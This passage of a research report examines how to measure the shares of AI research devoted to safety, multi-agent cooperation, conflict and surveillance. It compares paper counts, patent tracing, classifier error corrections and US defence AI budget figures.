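|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 of 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 of 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 of 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 of 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 of 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 of 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 of 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 of 11,979 |

The share rose about 25-fold, with the sharpest relative jump between 2023 and 2024. Some of this rise could come from researchers describing their work differently. Once safety became a popular subject, a researcher who had always studied unreliable models had more reason to use the word "safety" in an abstract, and a classifier that reads abstracts would then record a new safety paper. This relabeling probably doesn't account for most of the rise, but the count can't separate it from new research.

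The model then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subdomains. Interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, had 657 papers, and alignment training had 457. Multi-agent safety had 45, which is 1.9% of the safety papers and 0.08% of all the papers.

The model chose subdomains only for papers it had already classed as safety, so this count doesn't measure the total amount of research on cooperation. A paper about training agents to bargain or to share a fishery would normally be classed as general capabilities, and so be excluded from the 45, unless it presented the subject as a safety problem. The other three classes hold 53,466 papers. If just 1% of those dealt with cooperation, that would add about 535 papers, nearly twelve times the number in the multi-agent subdomain.

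The 45 papers on multi-agent safety may not all help anyone cooperate, because the topic can include collusion between agents or the spread of an attack from one agent to another. Each paper also gets only one subdomain, so a paper on checking compliance with an AI agreement might be among the 26 on policy and governance or the 53 on monitoring instead.

The safety class also contains a good deal of research on attacks. Adversarial robustness had 298 papers and red-teaming had 286, together a quarter of the total and 13 times as many as multi-agent safety. Adversarial robustness concerns inputs designed to make a model fail, and red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Many of these papers propose defences, but the attacks in others are dual-use, like the hacking agents that Happe and Cito examined. Counting all safety papers as strengthening cooperation would therefore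 include hundreds that need to be checked individually.

The count misses much of the research on both sides, because specialists in multi-agent systems and security researchers have their own conferences. It also omits workshops, preprints and reports. It includes only nine papers on AI control, the attempt to make a model safe to use even if it is trying to misbehave. That is very few for a subject with an active research community, which suggests that accepted conference papers are a poor guide to young fields.

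### Why safety is 2% in one count and 8% in another

ETO puts AI safety's share of all AI research at about 2%, about a quarter of the conferences' 8.3%. In its first count, published in April 2024, ETO estimated that about 30,000 articles on AI safety appeared from 2017 to 2022. Its 2025 update, *Still a drop in the bucket*, raised the estimate to about 45,000 for 2018 to 2023, which was still about 2% of AI research.

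The conference figure is higher mainly because it runs to 2026. From 2019 to 2022, the three conferences accepted 16,042 papers, and the model classed 114 of them (0.7%) as safety. ETO's share for roughly the same years is nearly three times that.

When the two counts cover the same period, their different definitions probably explain much of the remaining gap. ETO counts research that aims to make AI systems do their intended jobs with few harmful side effects in real use. This includes explainability, unwanted bias, fairness, and robustness to noisy data, much of which the conference count puts in other classes. ETO deliberately chose a broad definition and says its model sometimes includes articles that don't belong.

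To apply the definition, CSET staff labelled a set of articles by hand. ETO then devised simple rules, many based on keywords, and kept a rule only if at least 74% of the articles it picked out were about safety. ETO used these rules to roughly label a much larger set of articles, then trained a model on that set to do the final sorting.

The denominators differ even more. If 45,000 articles are about 2% of AI research, the total is roughly 2.25 million, while the three conferences accepted fewer than 23,000 papers from 2019 to 2023. ETO starts from a database that Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* put at 260 million scholarly articles, and its AI articles come from every kind of journal. Many presumably apply a known method to crops or medical scans, and safety is unlikely to be their main subject. Including them lowers ETO's safety share, although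 its broad definition of safety research raises it.

The 2% is also an average over six years in which safety's share of AI research was changing. Between 2017 and 2022, the number of safety articles increased by 315%, to a little over four times the starting number, while AI research as a whole more than doubled, according to ETO's *The state of global AI research*. Safety's share must therefore have risen, but it can't have much more than doubled.

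Comparing ETO's successive releases is risky. The newest country table lists 11,829 American safety articles for 2019 to 2024, or 21% of the world total, which implies a world total of about 56,000. The previous update attributed 30% of about 45,000 articles for 2018 to 2023 to American organisations, or about 13,500. Replacing 2018 with 2024 should have raised the American count, because the new table shows American output growing by 66% between 2019 and 2024, but the count fell by well over a thousand. ETO may have revised its data or changed how it treats articles with no recorded affiliation. Joining the two releases into one series would show a decline in American safety research, even though the newer release shows growth.

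The definitions also differ on cooperation. ETO's list of included topics mentions AI systems that coordinate with people or other non-AI agents, but not AI systems that coordinate with each other. Its definition ordinarily excludes the use of AI to solve safety problems in other fields, such as detecting intruders in computer networks. By the same reasoning, it would exclude a program that searches satellite images for treaty breaches. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt (2025)*, posted on a forum for effective altruists, classifies cooperative AI as safety research, along with mechanism design, the design of rules that lead self-interested parties to a good collective result. A paper on bargaining between AI agents could therefore count as safety research under this scheme but not under ETO's.

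### What AI companies publish

AI companies' research is of special interest because they have the most capable models and will release many of the agents that have to deal with one another. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) looked for papers on safe AI development by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024. They read through the companies' websites and searched a preprint server for safety terms in titles, keeping papers whose first author worked at one of the three. They found 80 papers and put each in the category that fitted it best, with 31 in enhancing human feedback, 19 in interpretability and none in multi-agent safety.

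Delaney and colleagues warn that the count of zero understates what the companies do. DeepMind has a team for game theory and multi-agent research, and it built Melting Pot, a set of tests of how agents behave in social situations, including whether they cooperate. But the search missed relevant work when the first author came from elsewhere, when DeepMind's website had no link to the paper, or when the title lacked the right words, as "Melting Pot 2.0" does. Faulty code also excluded some papers from an earlier version of the study, an error that Delaney and colleagues later corrected.

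Eighty papers is also a small sample for measuring something rare. If the companies devoted 1.9% of their safety papers to multi-agent safety, the same share as in the conference count, a sample of 80 would contain none about 21% of the time. The zero is therefore weak evidence that companies neglect the subject more than other researchers do.

However, companies may somewhat neglect multi-agent safety because responsibility is unclear when systems from several companies interact badly. Each company therefore has less to gain from preventing these failures than from preventing failures of its own system alone, for which it would clearly be responsible. For this reason, Delaney and colleagues expected multi-agent safety to progress slowly without outside funding, even though companies that sell agents have a commercial reason to make them work well together. They also point out that senior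 figures at Anthropic and Google DeepMind sit on the board of the Cooperative AI Foundation, which suggests more interest than the publications show.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covered more organisations and a longer period. It started with 9,439 papers on generative AI, published from January 2020 to March 2025 by five companies (the same three plus Meta and Microsoft) and six American universities. A search for words such as "risk", "bias" and "evaluation" roughly halved the set. A language model then rejected about two-thirds of the remaining papers, leaving 1,178 on safety and reliability, or 12.5% of the original total.

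One of the eight categories Strauss and colleagues use is "Multi-Agent and Agentic Safety". It includes the safety of a single agent acting alone, so even a large number of papers there would be little evidence of research on cooperation. Strauss and colleagues describe agentic safety research at the companies as notably absent, despite the boom in products that use agents. This supports the finding of Delaney and colleagues less than it seems to, because Strauss and colleagues reused part of Delaney and colleagues' dataset for Anthropic and OpenAI.

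They also searched all the papers for research on manipulation, using words such as "persuasion", "sycophancy" (a model's habit of flattering or agreeing with its user) and "addictive". After dividing credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, they counted the equivalent of 16 papers from the universities and 6 from the companies. Only 38% of the matching papers were in the safety and reliability set, so a count restricted to safety research would have missed most of them.

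| Count | What counts as safety | Out of what | Period | Safety share | Multi-agent work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | Broad, with fairness and explainability | English-language AI articles | 2018–2023 | About 2% | No separate figure |
| Three conferences | Narrower, with fairness and explainability in other classes | Papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | 2019–2026 | 4.2% (8.3% in 2026) | 45 of 2,328 safety papers |
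| Strauss and colleagues | Broad, including products already in use | Generative AI papers from five companies and six universities | January 2020 to March 2025 | 12.5% | Notably absent at companies |
| Delaney and colleagues | Technical work on safe development | Safety papers from three companies | January 2022 to July 2024 | Not measured | 0 of 80 safety papers |

The result of a count can depend on what is treated as one publication. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety? (2026)* used a language model to classify 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind by their titles alone, and found a robust downward trend in Anthropic's safety share. But it warns that a post on a company's front page is not equivalent to an entry in an index of papers, and suggests that Anthropic's product teams may have become more vocal. If a company announces more products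 on its blog, its safety share will fall even if its safety researchers publish as much as before.

### Following papers into patents

All of these counts sort papers by topic. Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues instead tried to find out how people used the papers, in *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (2023). They studied computer vision, the branch of AI that analyses images and video, using papers from 1990 to 2020 from the field's leading conference, CVPR. *Nature* published a later version in 2025.

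The researchers first linked the papers to patents that cite them, which gave more than 19,000 papers and 23,000 patents. Six researchers then read 100 of the papers and 100 of the patents closely. Of these, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents involved extracting data about humans, as Nature Asia (2025) also reported. The researchers then used this reading to list words that indicate surveillance. They tested each word by inspecting ten random patents that contained it, and dropped misleading words. "Store", for example, can mean a shop, but in patents it usually refers to computer memory. A program then searched every patent for the remaining words. The researchers counted any patent with at least one of these words as a surveillance patent, and every paper it cited as used in surveillance.

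Half of the 1990s papers that any patent cited were used in a surveillance patent, compared with 79% of those from the 2010s. The number of cited papers also more than tripled, from 664 to 2,327, so the number used in surveillance patents rose from about 330 to about 1,840. The number used only in other patents rose from about 330 to about 490. Kalluri and colleagues left papers from 2018 and 2019 out of these counts because a patent typically follows a paper by three or four years.

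The method can reveal uses that authors leave out of their abstracts. One paper in the sample describes a better way to classify objects. Its text never mentions people, but the tiny print in its first figure lists "person" and "person sitting" among the objects. Nothing in the abstract would have led a language model to connect the paper with surveillance.

The 79% counts only papers cited by at least one patent, so it is not the share of all computer-vision research that ends up in surveillance. It also depends on how many patents cite each paper. Across the whole collection, more than 11,000 of the 23,000 patents, or about half, contained an indicator word. If each patent had an even chance of containing one, a paper cited by one patent would have a 50% chance of counting as used in surveillance, and a paper cited by two would have a 75% chance. The share of papers could therefore rise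 from 50% to 79% simply because popular papers attracted more patents, or because patents became longer and contained more words of every kind. But Kalluri and colleagues also have separate evidence that the field changed. Words such as "person" and "action" became much more common in paper titles, while "edge" and "shape" became rarer.

Sorting by topic gives a very different picture of the same field. CSET's *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations* used language-processing software to identify the task addressed in each English-language computer-vision paper from 2015 to 2019. Less than 10% of the papers addressed tasks that could be used to watch people, such as face recognition and crowd counting. In China the figure was 6% in both 2015 and 2019.

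Both results can be right. CSET found that general-purpose tasks were the most common ones in computer-vision research, and general-purpose methods are useful to people who build surveillance systems. Much of the gap between under 10% and 79% comes from this dual use, because a count by topic puts a general method under neither conflict nor cooperation, while a count by use classifies it by how people have applied it. The rest comes from CSET's denominator, which includes papers that no patent cites, and from the broad definition of "surveillance" used by Kalluri and colleagues. They include technology that analyses homes, offices and streets, so a patent for modelling traffic can qualify.

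Surveillance is not the same as conflict, either. A camera that tracks people can help a government intimidate its critics, and a similar camera can help inspectors check that soldiers have left a border. An indicator word in a patent doesn't show which use a camera will have.

An analyst could use the same procedure for cooperation by tracing papers on bargaining or commitment to patents for online dispute resolution or automatic contracts. The count would probably be too low, because companies patent things they hope to sell, and mediators and treaty inspectors seldom patent their methods. Military secrecy would also make the count for conflict too low, by an amount that outsiders can't observe.

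## How far can labelling errors distort the counts?

All the counts of published papers depend on a classifier, which may be a keyword rule, a human coder or a language model. A classifier misses some papers that belong in a category and includes some that don't. Its sensitivity is the share of members it finds, and its specificity is the share of non-members it leaves out. Rare categories are the hardest to count because nearly all papers are non-members, and even a tiny error rate among these non-members can produce more false members than true ones.

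### How a 2:1 lead can turn around

The share of papers that a classifier reports is the sum of the members it finds and the non-members it includes by mistake:

apparent share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Suppose that 0.5% of 100,000 papers are about cooperation and 1.0% are about conflict, and that an analyst uses a separate classifier for each.

| | Cooperation | Conflict |
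|---|---|---|
| True number of papers | 500 | 1,000 |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Specificity | 0.99 | 0.998 |
| Members found | 0.90 × 500 = 450 | 0.70 × 1,000 = 700 |
| Non-members included | 0.01 × 99,500 = 995 | 0.002 × 99,000 = 198 |
| Reported number | 1,445 | 898 |
| Apparent share | 1.445% | 0.898% |

The analyst reports 1.6 times as many papers on cooperation as on conflict, when conflict papers are actually twice as common. Fewer than a third of the papers labelled as cooperation are about cooperation, even though both classifiers sound good and the cooperation classifier finds 90% of the cooperation papers.

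Labelling errors also distort growth rates, here in the opposite direction. If the true shares of both kinds of research doubled, the apparent share of cooperation would rise by 31%, from 1.445% to 1.89%, while that of conflict would rise by 78%. The analyst would wrongly conclude that cooperation is ahead and that conflict is growing more than twice as fast. Real categories can be even rarer than these. In the August 2026 conference count, wrongly including 0.08% of papers would have been enough to produce all 45 papers on multi-agent safety.

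### Correcting the share

An analyst who knows the error rates can turn the formula around:

true share = (apparent share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For cooperation this gives (0.01445 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00445 / 0.89, or 0.5%. For conflict it gives 0.00698 / 0.698, or 1.0%. This method is called the Rogan–Gladen correction and was published in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to labels from language models and estimates the error rates from a calibration set, a sample that people have also labelled.

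The calibration set is the weak point. Suppose people check 500 papers that are not about cooperation and find that the classifier labelled 5 of them as cooperation papers. The best estimate of its specificity is 0.99, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.977 to 0.997.

| Specificity | Corrected share of cooperation |
|---|---|
| 0.997 | 1.28% |
| 0.995 | 1.06% |
| 0.990 | 0.50% |
| 0.985 | −0.06% |
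| 0.977 | −0.97% |

Even after checking 500 papers, the analyst can't tell whether cooperation is more or less common than conflict. Estimating the rate of false inclusions to within 0.1 percentage points would require checking about 38,000 papers that don't belong to the category. Sensitivity matters much less. If it were 0.80 instead of 0.90, the corrected share would be 0.56%.

This happens with real data. *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) reanalysed a survey of Covid-19 infections in Santa Clara County, California, where 1.5% of people tested positive and the test's estimated false-positive rate was 0.5%. When the analysis allowed for uncertainty about that rate, the probability distribution for the share of people infected had a second peak at zero. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to the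 rate at which language models recommend items missing from a catalogue. For one film catalogue, specificity was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero.

Comparing two groups, such as two countries or periods, is harder still because the classifier may make different mistakes in each. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected two experimental groups separately, using 48 calibration items for each. The resulting interval for the difference between the groups ran from −15 to +20 percentage points.

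### How well do human coders agree?

Calibration assumes that the human labels are right. Researchers usually check this by having two people code the same papers independently. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of papers that both coders label alike, but for a rare category it is nearly always high. Here two coders each assign 10 of 1,000 papers to cooperation:

| | Coder B: cooperation | Coder B: other |
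|---|---|---|
| Coder A: cooperation | 2 | 8 |
| Coder A: other | 8 | 982 |

They agree on 984 papers, or 98.4%. Yet of the 18 papers that at least one of them chose, they agree on only 2. Cohen's kappa allows for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If each coder picked 1% of the papers at random, they would agree on 98.02% of papers (0.01² + 0.99²). With raw agreement of 98.4%, kappa is therefore (0.984 − 0.9802) / (1 − 0.9802), or about 0.19, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If the category covered half the papers, the same raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.97.

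Kappa can also be low despite high agreement when a category covers nearly everything. *Reproducibility of the STARD checklist*, a study of how well medical papers report diagnostic tests, found 94% agreement on one item but a kappa below zero, because 97% of the papers satisfied that item. A low kappa in such a case doesn't prove that the coders were careless. Publishing the whole two-by-two table is safer than reporting kappa alone.

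Some disagreement comes from the subject itself. Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025), in *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, measured how much assessments of dual-use research in the life sciences vary. They asked 18 experienced reviewers and 49 students to assess up to four real student projects each, using a form adapted from US government guidance. The experts' ratings varied at least as much as the students', and for two of the projects the experts' risk ratings covered four of the five points on the scale.

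Participants also said which of eight precautions they would recommend, from extra training to stopping the project. Two randomly chosen experts agreed on 60% of these, which is hardly better than chance. The experts recommended about 30% of the precautions on average, and two people choosing at random at that rate would agree on 58%. When Greene and colleagues asked what share of synthetic biology research could be dual-use research of concern, the experts' answers ranged from 3% to 100%.

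Greene and colleagues chose projects that were neither clearly safe nor clearly dangerous, and the reviewers worked alone. Typical papers reviewed by a group would probably produce less disagreement, but group review can also hide disagreement. Two of the eight experts who assessed one project would have considered stopping it. If a quarter of all such experts shared that view, 24% of randomly chosen five-person panels would include nobody who held it.

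Measurements of agreement between labellers are harder to find for AI research. Kalluri and colleagues had more than one person read half of the 200 papers and patents they studied closely, and the readers discussed each one until they agreed. This probably improved the labels, but consensus labels don't show how often the readers disagreed at first. In *The Weaponization of Computer Vision* (Garcia and Katirai, 2026), one author did most of the labelling of companies that sponsor computer-vision conferences, and the other reviewed those labelled as surveillance. This review can remove companies wrongly labelled as surveillance but can't find those the first labeller missed.

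### Language models as coders

Conclusions drawn from language models' labels may also be wrong. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of this among the studies discussed here, in *Large Language Model Hacking*. They use "LLM hacking" to mean reaching a wrong conclusion because of the choice of language model, prompt or settings, whether by accident or on purpose.

Researchers took 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets used in published social science and had 18 models produce 13 million labels, using several prompts for each task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They ran each test with both the human labels and the models' labels, and counted a conclusion from the models' labels as wrong if it differed from the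 one from the human labels.

| Source of labels | Finds a difference where human labels show none | Misses a difference | Reverses a difference | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The overall risk is the average of the error rate when there was no difference to find and the error rate when there was one. GPT-4o had the lowest risk of all the models, but even when it correctly found a difference, its estimate of the size was off by 40% on average. That matters for anyone who wants a ratio of conflict to cooperation.

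Of the variation that Baumann and colleagues could account for, the task explained 21% and the wording of the prompt less than 1%. Agreement among human coders did not predict which tasks were safe to give to a model. But an analyst who is free to choose among models and prompts can often find a combination that gives a false result. At least one combination produced a significant difference for 94% of the hypotheses without a real one, and at least one reversed the real difference for 68% of the hypotheses that had one. An analyst should therefore choose the model and prompt before seeing the results, and report every combination tried.

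Wrong conclusions were most common when the result based on human labels was close to the usual threshold of statistical significance, where tiny changes in the labels can make it significant or not, but they were also frequent far from the threshold. The models in the study are now old, and the larger ones did better, but results from another task suggest that newer models still make too many mistakes for very rare categories. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar, with a sensitivity of 0.87 and a specificity of 0.97. If 0.5% of papers were about cooperation, a classifier with those error rates would wrongly include about seven papers for each one it correctly found.

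Baumann and colleagues found that 100 human labels alone kept false differences to around 10%, and that 1,000 did better on average than every method involving a model. An analyst of cooperation research can't simply label a random sample by hand, because it may contain too few relevant papers. In the invented example, 1,000 papers chosen at random would include only about five on cooperation.

### Combining machine and human labels

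Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, proposed a way to use both kinds of label. A model labels everything, people label a random sample, and the analyst uses the sample to measure how far the model is off:

estimated share = machine share in all papers + (human share − machine share) in the sample

Suppose people read 2,000 of the 100,000 papers and assign 10 to cooperation, while the machine assigned 29 of the same 2,000. The correction is (10 − 29) / 2,000, or −0.95 percentage points, which lowers the estimate from 1.445% to about 0.5%. Unlike the Rogan–Gladen correction, this method needs no separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity, and it is right on average however biased the machine is.

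The estimate may still be imprecise. In this example the machine mislabels about 1% of papers, twice the share that are about cooperation, so its labels add more noise than they remove. The margin of error is about 0.45 percentage points, compared with 0.31 for the 2,000 human labels alone. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, 2023) gives the machine labels less weight when they are less informative, so the result is essentially never worse than using human labels alone. Here the best weight is about 0.31, which reduces the margin to 0.26 points, a small gain for labelling 100,000 papers.

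Choosing carefully which papers people read helps more than correcting the counts afterwards. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested this on three sets of human preferences between AI answers and on 19 question-answering systems. They grouped items with similar machine scores and sampled from each group in proportion to its size. With this sampling, the best fixed correction of the kind they tested reduced the mean squared error by only another 1–5% in their main comparisons.

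Proportional sampling suits common categories. Of 3,000 papers sampled that way in the invented example, only 43 would come from those labelled as cooperation, so people should read a larger fraction of the papers that the machine picks out. One reasonable plan, assuming that the two labels never overlap and that all the missed papers are in the last group, would be:

| Machine label | Papers | Papers for people to read |
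|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 1,445 | 500 |
| Conflict | 898 | 300 |
| Neither | 97,657 | 2,200 |

The analyst would multiply the share of true members in each group by the group's size, then add the results. Conflict would then be ahead by 500 papers, give or take about 250. With 3,000 papers chosen entirely at random, the margin of error would be about 430, barely small enough to show which kind of research is ahead. Separate estimates for each year or country would each need a sample of this size, because error rates may differ between them.

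Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the last group. It contains 50 missed papers on cooperation, and a sample of 2,200 would include none of them about one time in three. The estimate would then be too low and look more precise than it is.

Waldetoft, Torgander and Magnusson (2025), in *Prediction-powered estimators for finite population statistics in highly imbalanced textual data*, ran into this problem when they estimated how many of nearly 1.5 million Swedish police reports from 2022 described hate crimes. They first read 100 reports that their model had labelled as hate crimes and 100 that it had not. They found 60 hate crimes in the first group and none in the second, which gave an estimate of 4,618 with a standard error of just 263.

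They then drew 200 reports with probability proportional to the model's score, so likely hate crimes came up more often but any report could be drawn. This gave an estimate of 6,051 with a standard error of 548. A simple random sample would have needed about 28,000 reports to be as precise. An analyst of AI research could sample the "neither" group in the same way if the classifier gives a score and not only a label.

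The gain would probably be smaller for cooperation research. Waldetoft and colleagues trained their model on about 158,000 police reports, 108,000 of which experts had labelled, and nobody seems to have a comparable collection of papers on cooperation. Their study also shows why researchers should calibrate a classifier on the whole range of papers. The model's F1 score, which combines missed and false cases into one measure, was 96% on reports that the police had already marked as possible hate crimes, but about 80% on all reports from the year.

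### Errors that a larger sample does not cure

Random error shrinks as the sample grows, because mistakes in one direction tend to offset mistakes in the other. Systematic error shifts every sample in the same direction, so a larger sample doesn't reduce it. Suppose a third of all conflict papers have no military words in their titles and abstracts. Coders who read only titles and abstracts would then find at most about 670 of every 1,000 conflict papers. Prediction-powered inference would reproduce this error, because it uses the human coders' labels to correct the machine's.

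Kalluri and colleagues found this kind of language in computer vision. One paper defines "objects" to include human body parts. Another describes a way to find the important regions of an image and never mentions people in its text or figures, but its datasets include people walking on a pavement. About 11% of the papers and patents the researchers read closely referred only to "images", "objects" or similar, without saying whether these included people.

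Garcia and Katirai's study of conference sponsors gives a rough idea of how large such an error can be. They searched the websites of 469 companies and research institutes, then news reports and outside databases, and found military or surveillance ties for 44%. Some companies described surveillance as "smart cities", and about 30% of those with ties did not disclose them publicly. Using only the sponsors' own websites, Garcia and Katirai would have found ties for about 31%. Even 44% may be too low, because some ties may have left no public evidence.

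Evasive wording probably makes counts based on abstracts understate conflict research more than cooperation research, because authors have reasons to avoid the vocabulary of war and few reasons to avoid that of cooperation. The size of this error can also change from year to year, for instance if military contracts become more respectable and authors begin to mention them. Correcting it requires evidence from outside the abstract. For a few hundred of the sampled papers, coders could read the full text, look at the figures and datasets, and trace the funding and later patents. Comparing those labels with the labels from abstracts would show roughly how often evasive wording leads to a wrong label, except where the work itself is secret.

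## What does the money show?

Knowing who paid for a paper can help a coder classify it correctly when its abstract is misleading. An observer can also count money instead of papers, which avoids giving a student's side project the same weight as a programme with 200 engineers. But budget records seldom describe the work in detail, and most cover much more than research.

### One dollar can appear in several records

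Research money leaves a record at each step between the government or donor that provides it and the people who do the work.

| Record | What the figure means | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Budget request | What a government department wants to spend | The legislature may refuse |
| Appropriation | What the legislature allows the department to spend | The spending may take several years |
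| Contract | What a buyer agrees to pay a supplier | The headline value is often a ceiling |
| Research grant | What a funder awards for a described project | The total may cover one year or five |
| Private investment | What investors pay for a share of a company | Much of it may go on factories and sales |
| Philanthropic commitment | What a donor promises | The donor may pay it out slowly, or not in full |

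Suppose a defence department requests $10 million for a project and the legislature appropriates it. The department then signs a $10 million contract with a company, which passes $4 million on to a university. Adding up the request, the appropriation, the contract and the university's share gives $34 million, although the department spent only $10 million.

Many records also combine spending on research, procurement and deployment. Research creates new abilities, procurement buys more copies of existing ones, and deployment spending pays for the people, computers and electricity needed to use them. The research figure is the most useful for finding out which abilities are advancing. Procurement affects progress indirectly, because a company that expects large orders has a reason to spend more of its own money on research.

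### What the US military requested for AI

The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, requested $1.45 trillion for the fiscal year that began on 1 October 2026. Its *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) lists $58.5 billion of this under AI and a system for linking the sensors, commanders and weapons of all the armed services.

| Part of the AI request | Billions of dollars | Main activity |
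|---|---|---|
| Computing centres and related infrastructure, under the name "AI Arsenal" | 46.0 | Infrastructure |
| Putting existing AI into equipment, software and routine work | 6.8 | Deployment |
| Two systems that help commanders make decisions and direct fire | 2.3 | Deployment |
| Leading-edge research and development on AI | 2.2 | Research |
| Remainder | 1.2 | Unclear |

Research accounts for $2.2 billion of the $58.5 billion total, or less than 4%, and even that includes AI for the department's business functions. The apparent growth also depends on which budget line is used. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024) puts the department's 2024 request for AI research, development, testing and evaluation at $1.8 billion. Comparing that with the full $58.5 billion gives a 32-fold increase in three years. Comparing it with the $2.2 billion for research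 gives a rise of about 22%, though even these two figures may not cover quite the same work.

The department lists another $54.0 billion for autonomous and remotely operated vehicles, and $53.6 billion for an initiative it calls Drone Dominance. Both figures include the same $39.2 billion, so adding them would count that money twice. The other $14.4 billion of Drone Dominance is for stopping enemy drones. The ability to shoot down an attacking drone isn't an ability to attack, coerce, deceive or exploit, so more than a quarter of the initiative may fall outside conflict capabilities.

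### When "research" buys drones and minerals

An analyst who treated the whole "research, development, test and evaluation" account in the 2027 American defence budget request as research would badly overstate research spending. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) puts all $53.6 billion for Drone Dominance in this account, on a single line for prototypes. But $16.9 billion of that would buy drones and other unmanned vehicles, and $4.3 billion would pay for the training, staff and upkeep needed to operate them.

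The same account contains $24.3 billion to increase supplies of critical minerals and $16.3 billion for other parts of the defence industry, such as suppliers of rocket motors. Together with the drones, these make up about 94% of the $100.5 billion in one-off money that the department requested for its central research account. The $46.0 billion for AI computing comes under procurement and operations, although researchers could use the computers to train new models. An analyst who relied on the account names would count spending on minerals as research and leave out the computers.

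A narrower category, science and technology, comes closer to what most people mean by research. It covers all fields and not only AI.

| Billions of dollars | 2025, actual | 2026, enacted | 2027, requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Applied research | 6.2 | 7.9 | 6.1 |
| Advanced technology development | 9.8 | 17.5 | 17.4 |
| Total | 18.7 | 27.8 | 25.7 |

The total would be 37% higher in 2027 than in 2025, while basic research would be 22% lower. The military is therefore moving money towards technologies closer to use. This makes its research easier to label, since a guidance system has a clearer purpose than a theorem, but the figures show little about how much of that research concerns AI.

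### Most of the AI money may never arrive

The 2027 figures are requests, and much of the money depends on a law that Congress has not passed. According to the Congressional Research Service, the department split its request into discretionary money, which Congress provides through its regular yearly spending bills, and mandatory money, which would come through a special procedure called reconciliation. All of the $46.0 billion for AI computing and the $53.6 billion for Drone Dominance is mandatory.

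After the midterm elections, McDougall (2026) judged in *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown* that a reconciliation bill was probably no longer an option. In *Coons*, Beinart (2026) reported that the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence appropriations subcommittee said later in November that Congress was out of time to pass one. The regular bill wasn't finished either. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) describes a department operating under a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that usually keeps spending near the previous year's level.

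The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* shows how far an appropriation can differ from a request. The committee moved nearly $69 billion of the proposed mandatory spending into its regular bill, but only $3 billion of additional money went to the group that would run Drone Dominance, less than 6% of what the department wanted for it. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the committee argued that progress on drones and other priorities requires steady funding, not just one-time injections of cash.

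An analyst could thus record the same programme's 2027 funding as $53.6 billion requested, $3 billion in a committee's bill, or nothing yet enacted. If Congress provides none of the mandatory money and doesn't replace it, at most $12.5 billion of the AI request and $14.8 billion of the autonomy request will remain. A graph that joined enacted figures for 2026 to requested figures for 2027 would show a large increase that may not happen. One $4.2 billion line for AI computing had no funding in 2025 or 2026, according to the trade website Defence Blog, so its percentage growth can't be calculated.

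### An earlier attempt to isolate AI research

CSET tried to work out how much of the US military's science and technology budget went to AI and autonomy. It found that the answer varied with the definitions, partly because the two subjects overlap. More than two-thirds of the money for AI-related research was also for autonomy, but less than a third of the money for autonomy-related research was also for AI.

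These fractions imply that the autonomy total was more than twice the AI total. Suppose $900 million went to AI, and exactly two-thirds of it, $600 million, was also for autonomy. If that $600 million was a third of the autonomy money, autonomy received $1,800 million. The two totals add up to $2,700 million, but the military would have spent only $2,100 million on the two subjects together, because the sum counts the shared $600 million twice.

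Spending on basic AI research was even harder to isolate. Three programmes accounted for about 80% of the money that CSET assigned to it. They were the Defense Research Sciences programme at DARPA (the Pentagon's advanced research agency), a Navy programme of the same name, and the Air Force's University Research Initiatives. CSET called the programme totals highly inflated because they included research unrelated to AI. If only a fifth of the money in the three programmes went to AI, and the rest of the estimate was correct, $36 of every $100 in the estimate would have gone to basic AI research.

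The same problem would affect a count of cooperation research, probably more severely. CSET found that only 11 of 287 AI-related research components mentioned the word "trust", and it was interested in soldiers' trust in machines, not trust between rivals. If the defence budget funds a mediator's tool or a method for checking a ceasefire, that work is probably a small part of a programme with a general name.

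### Investors and other countries

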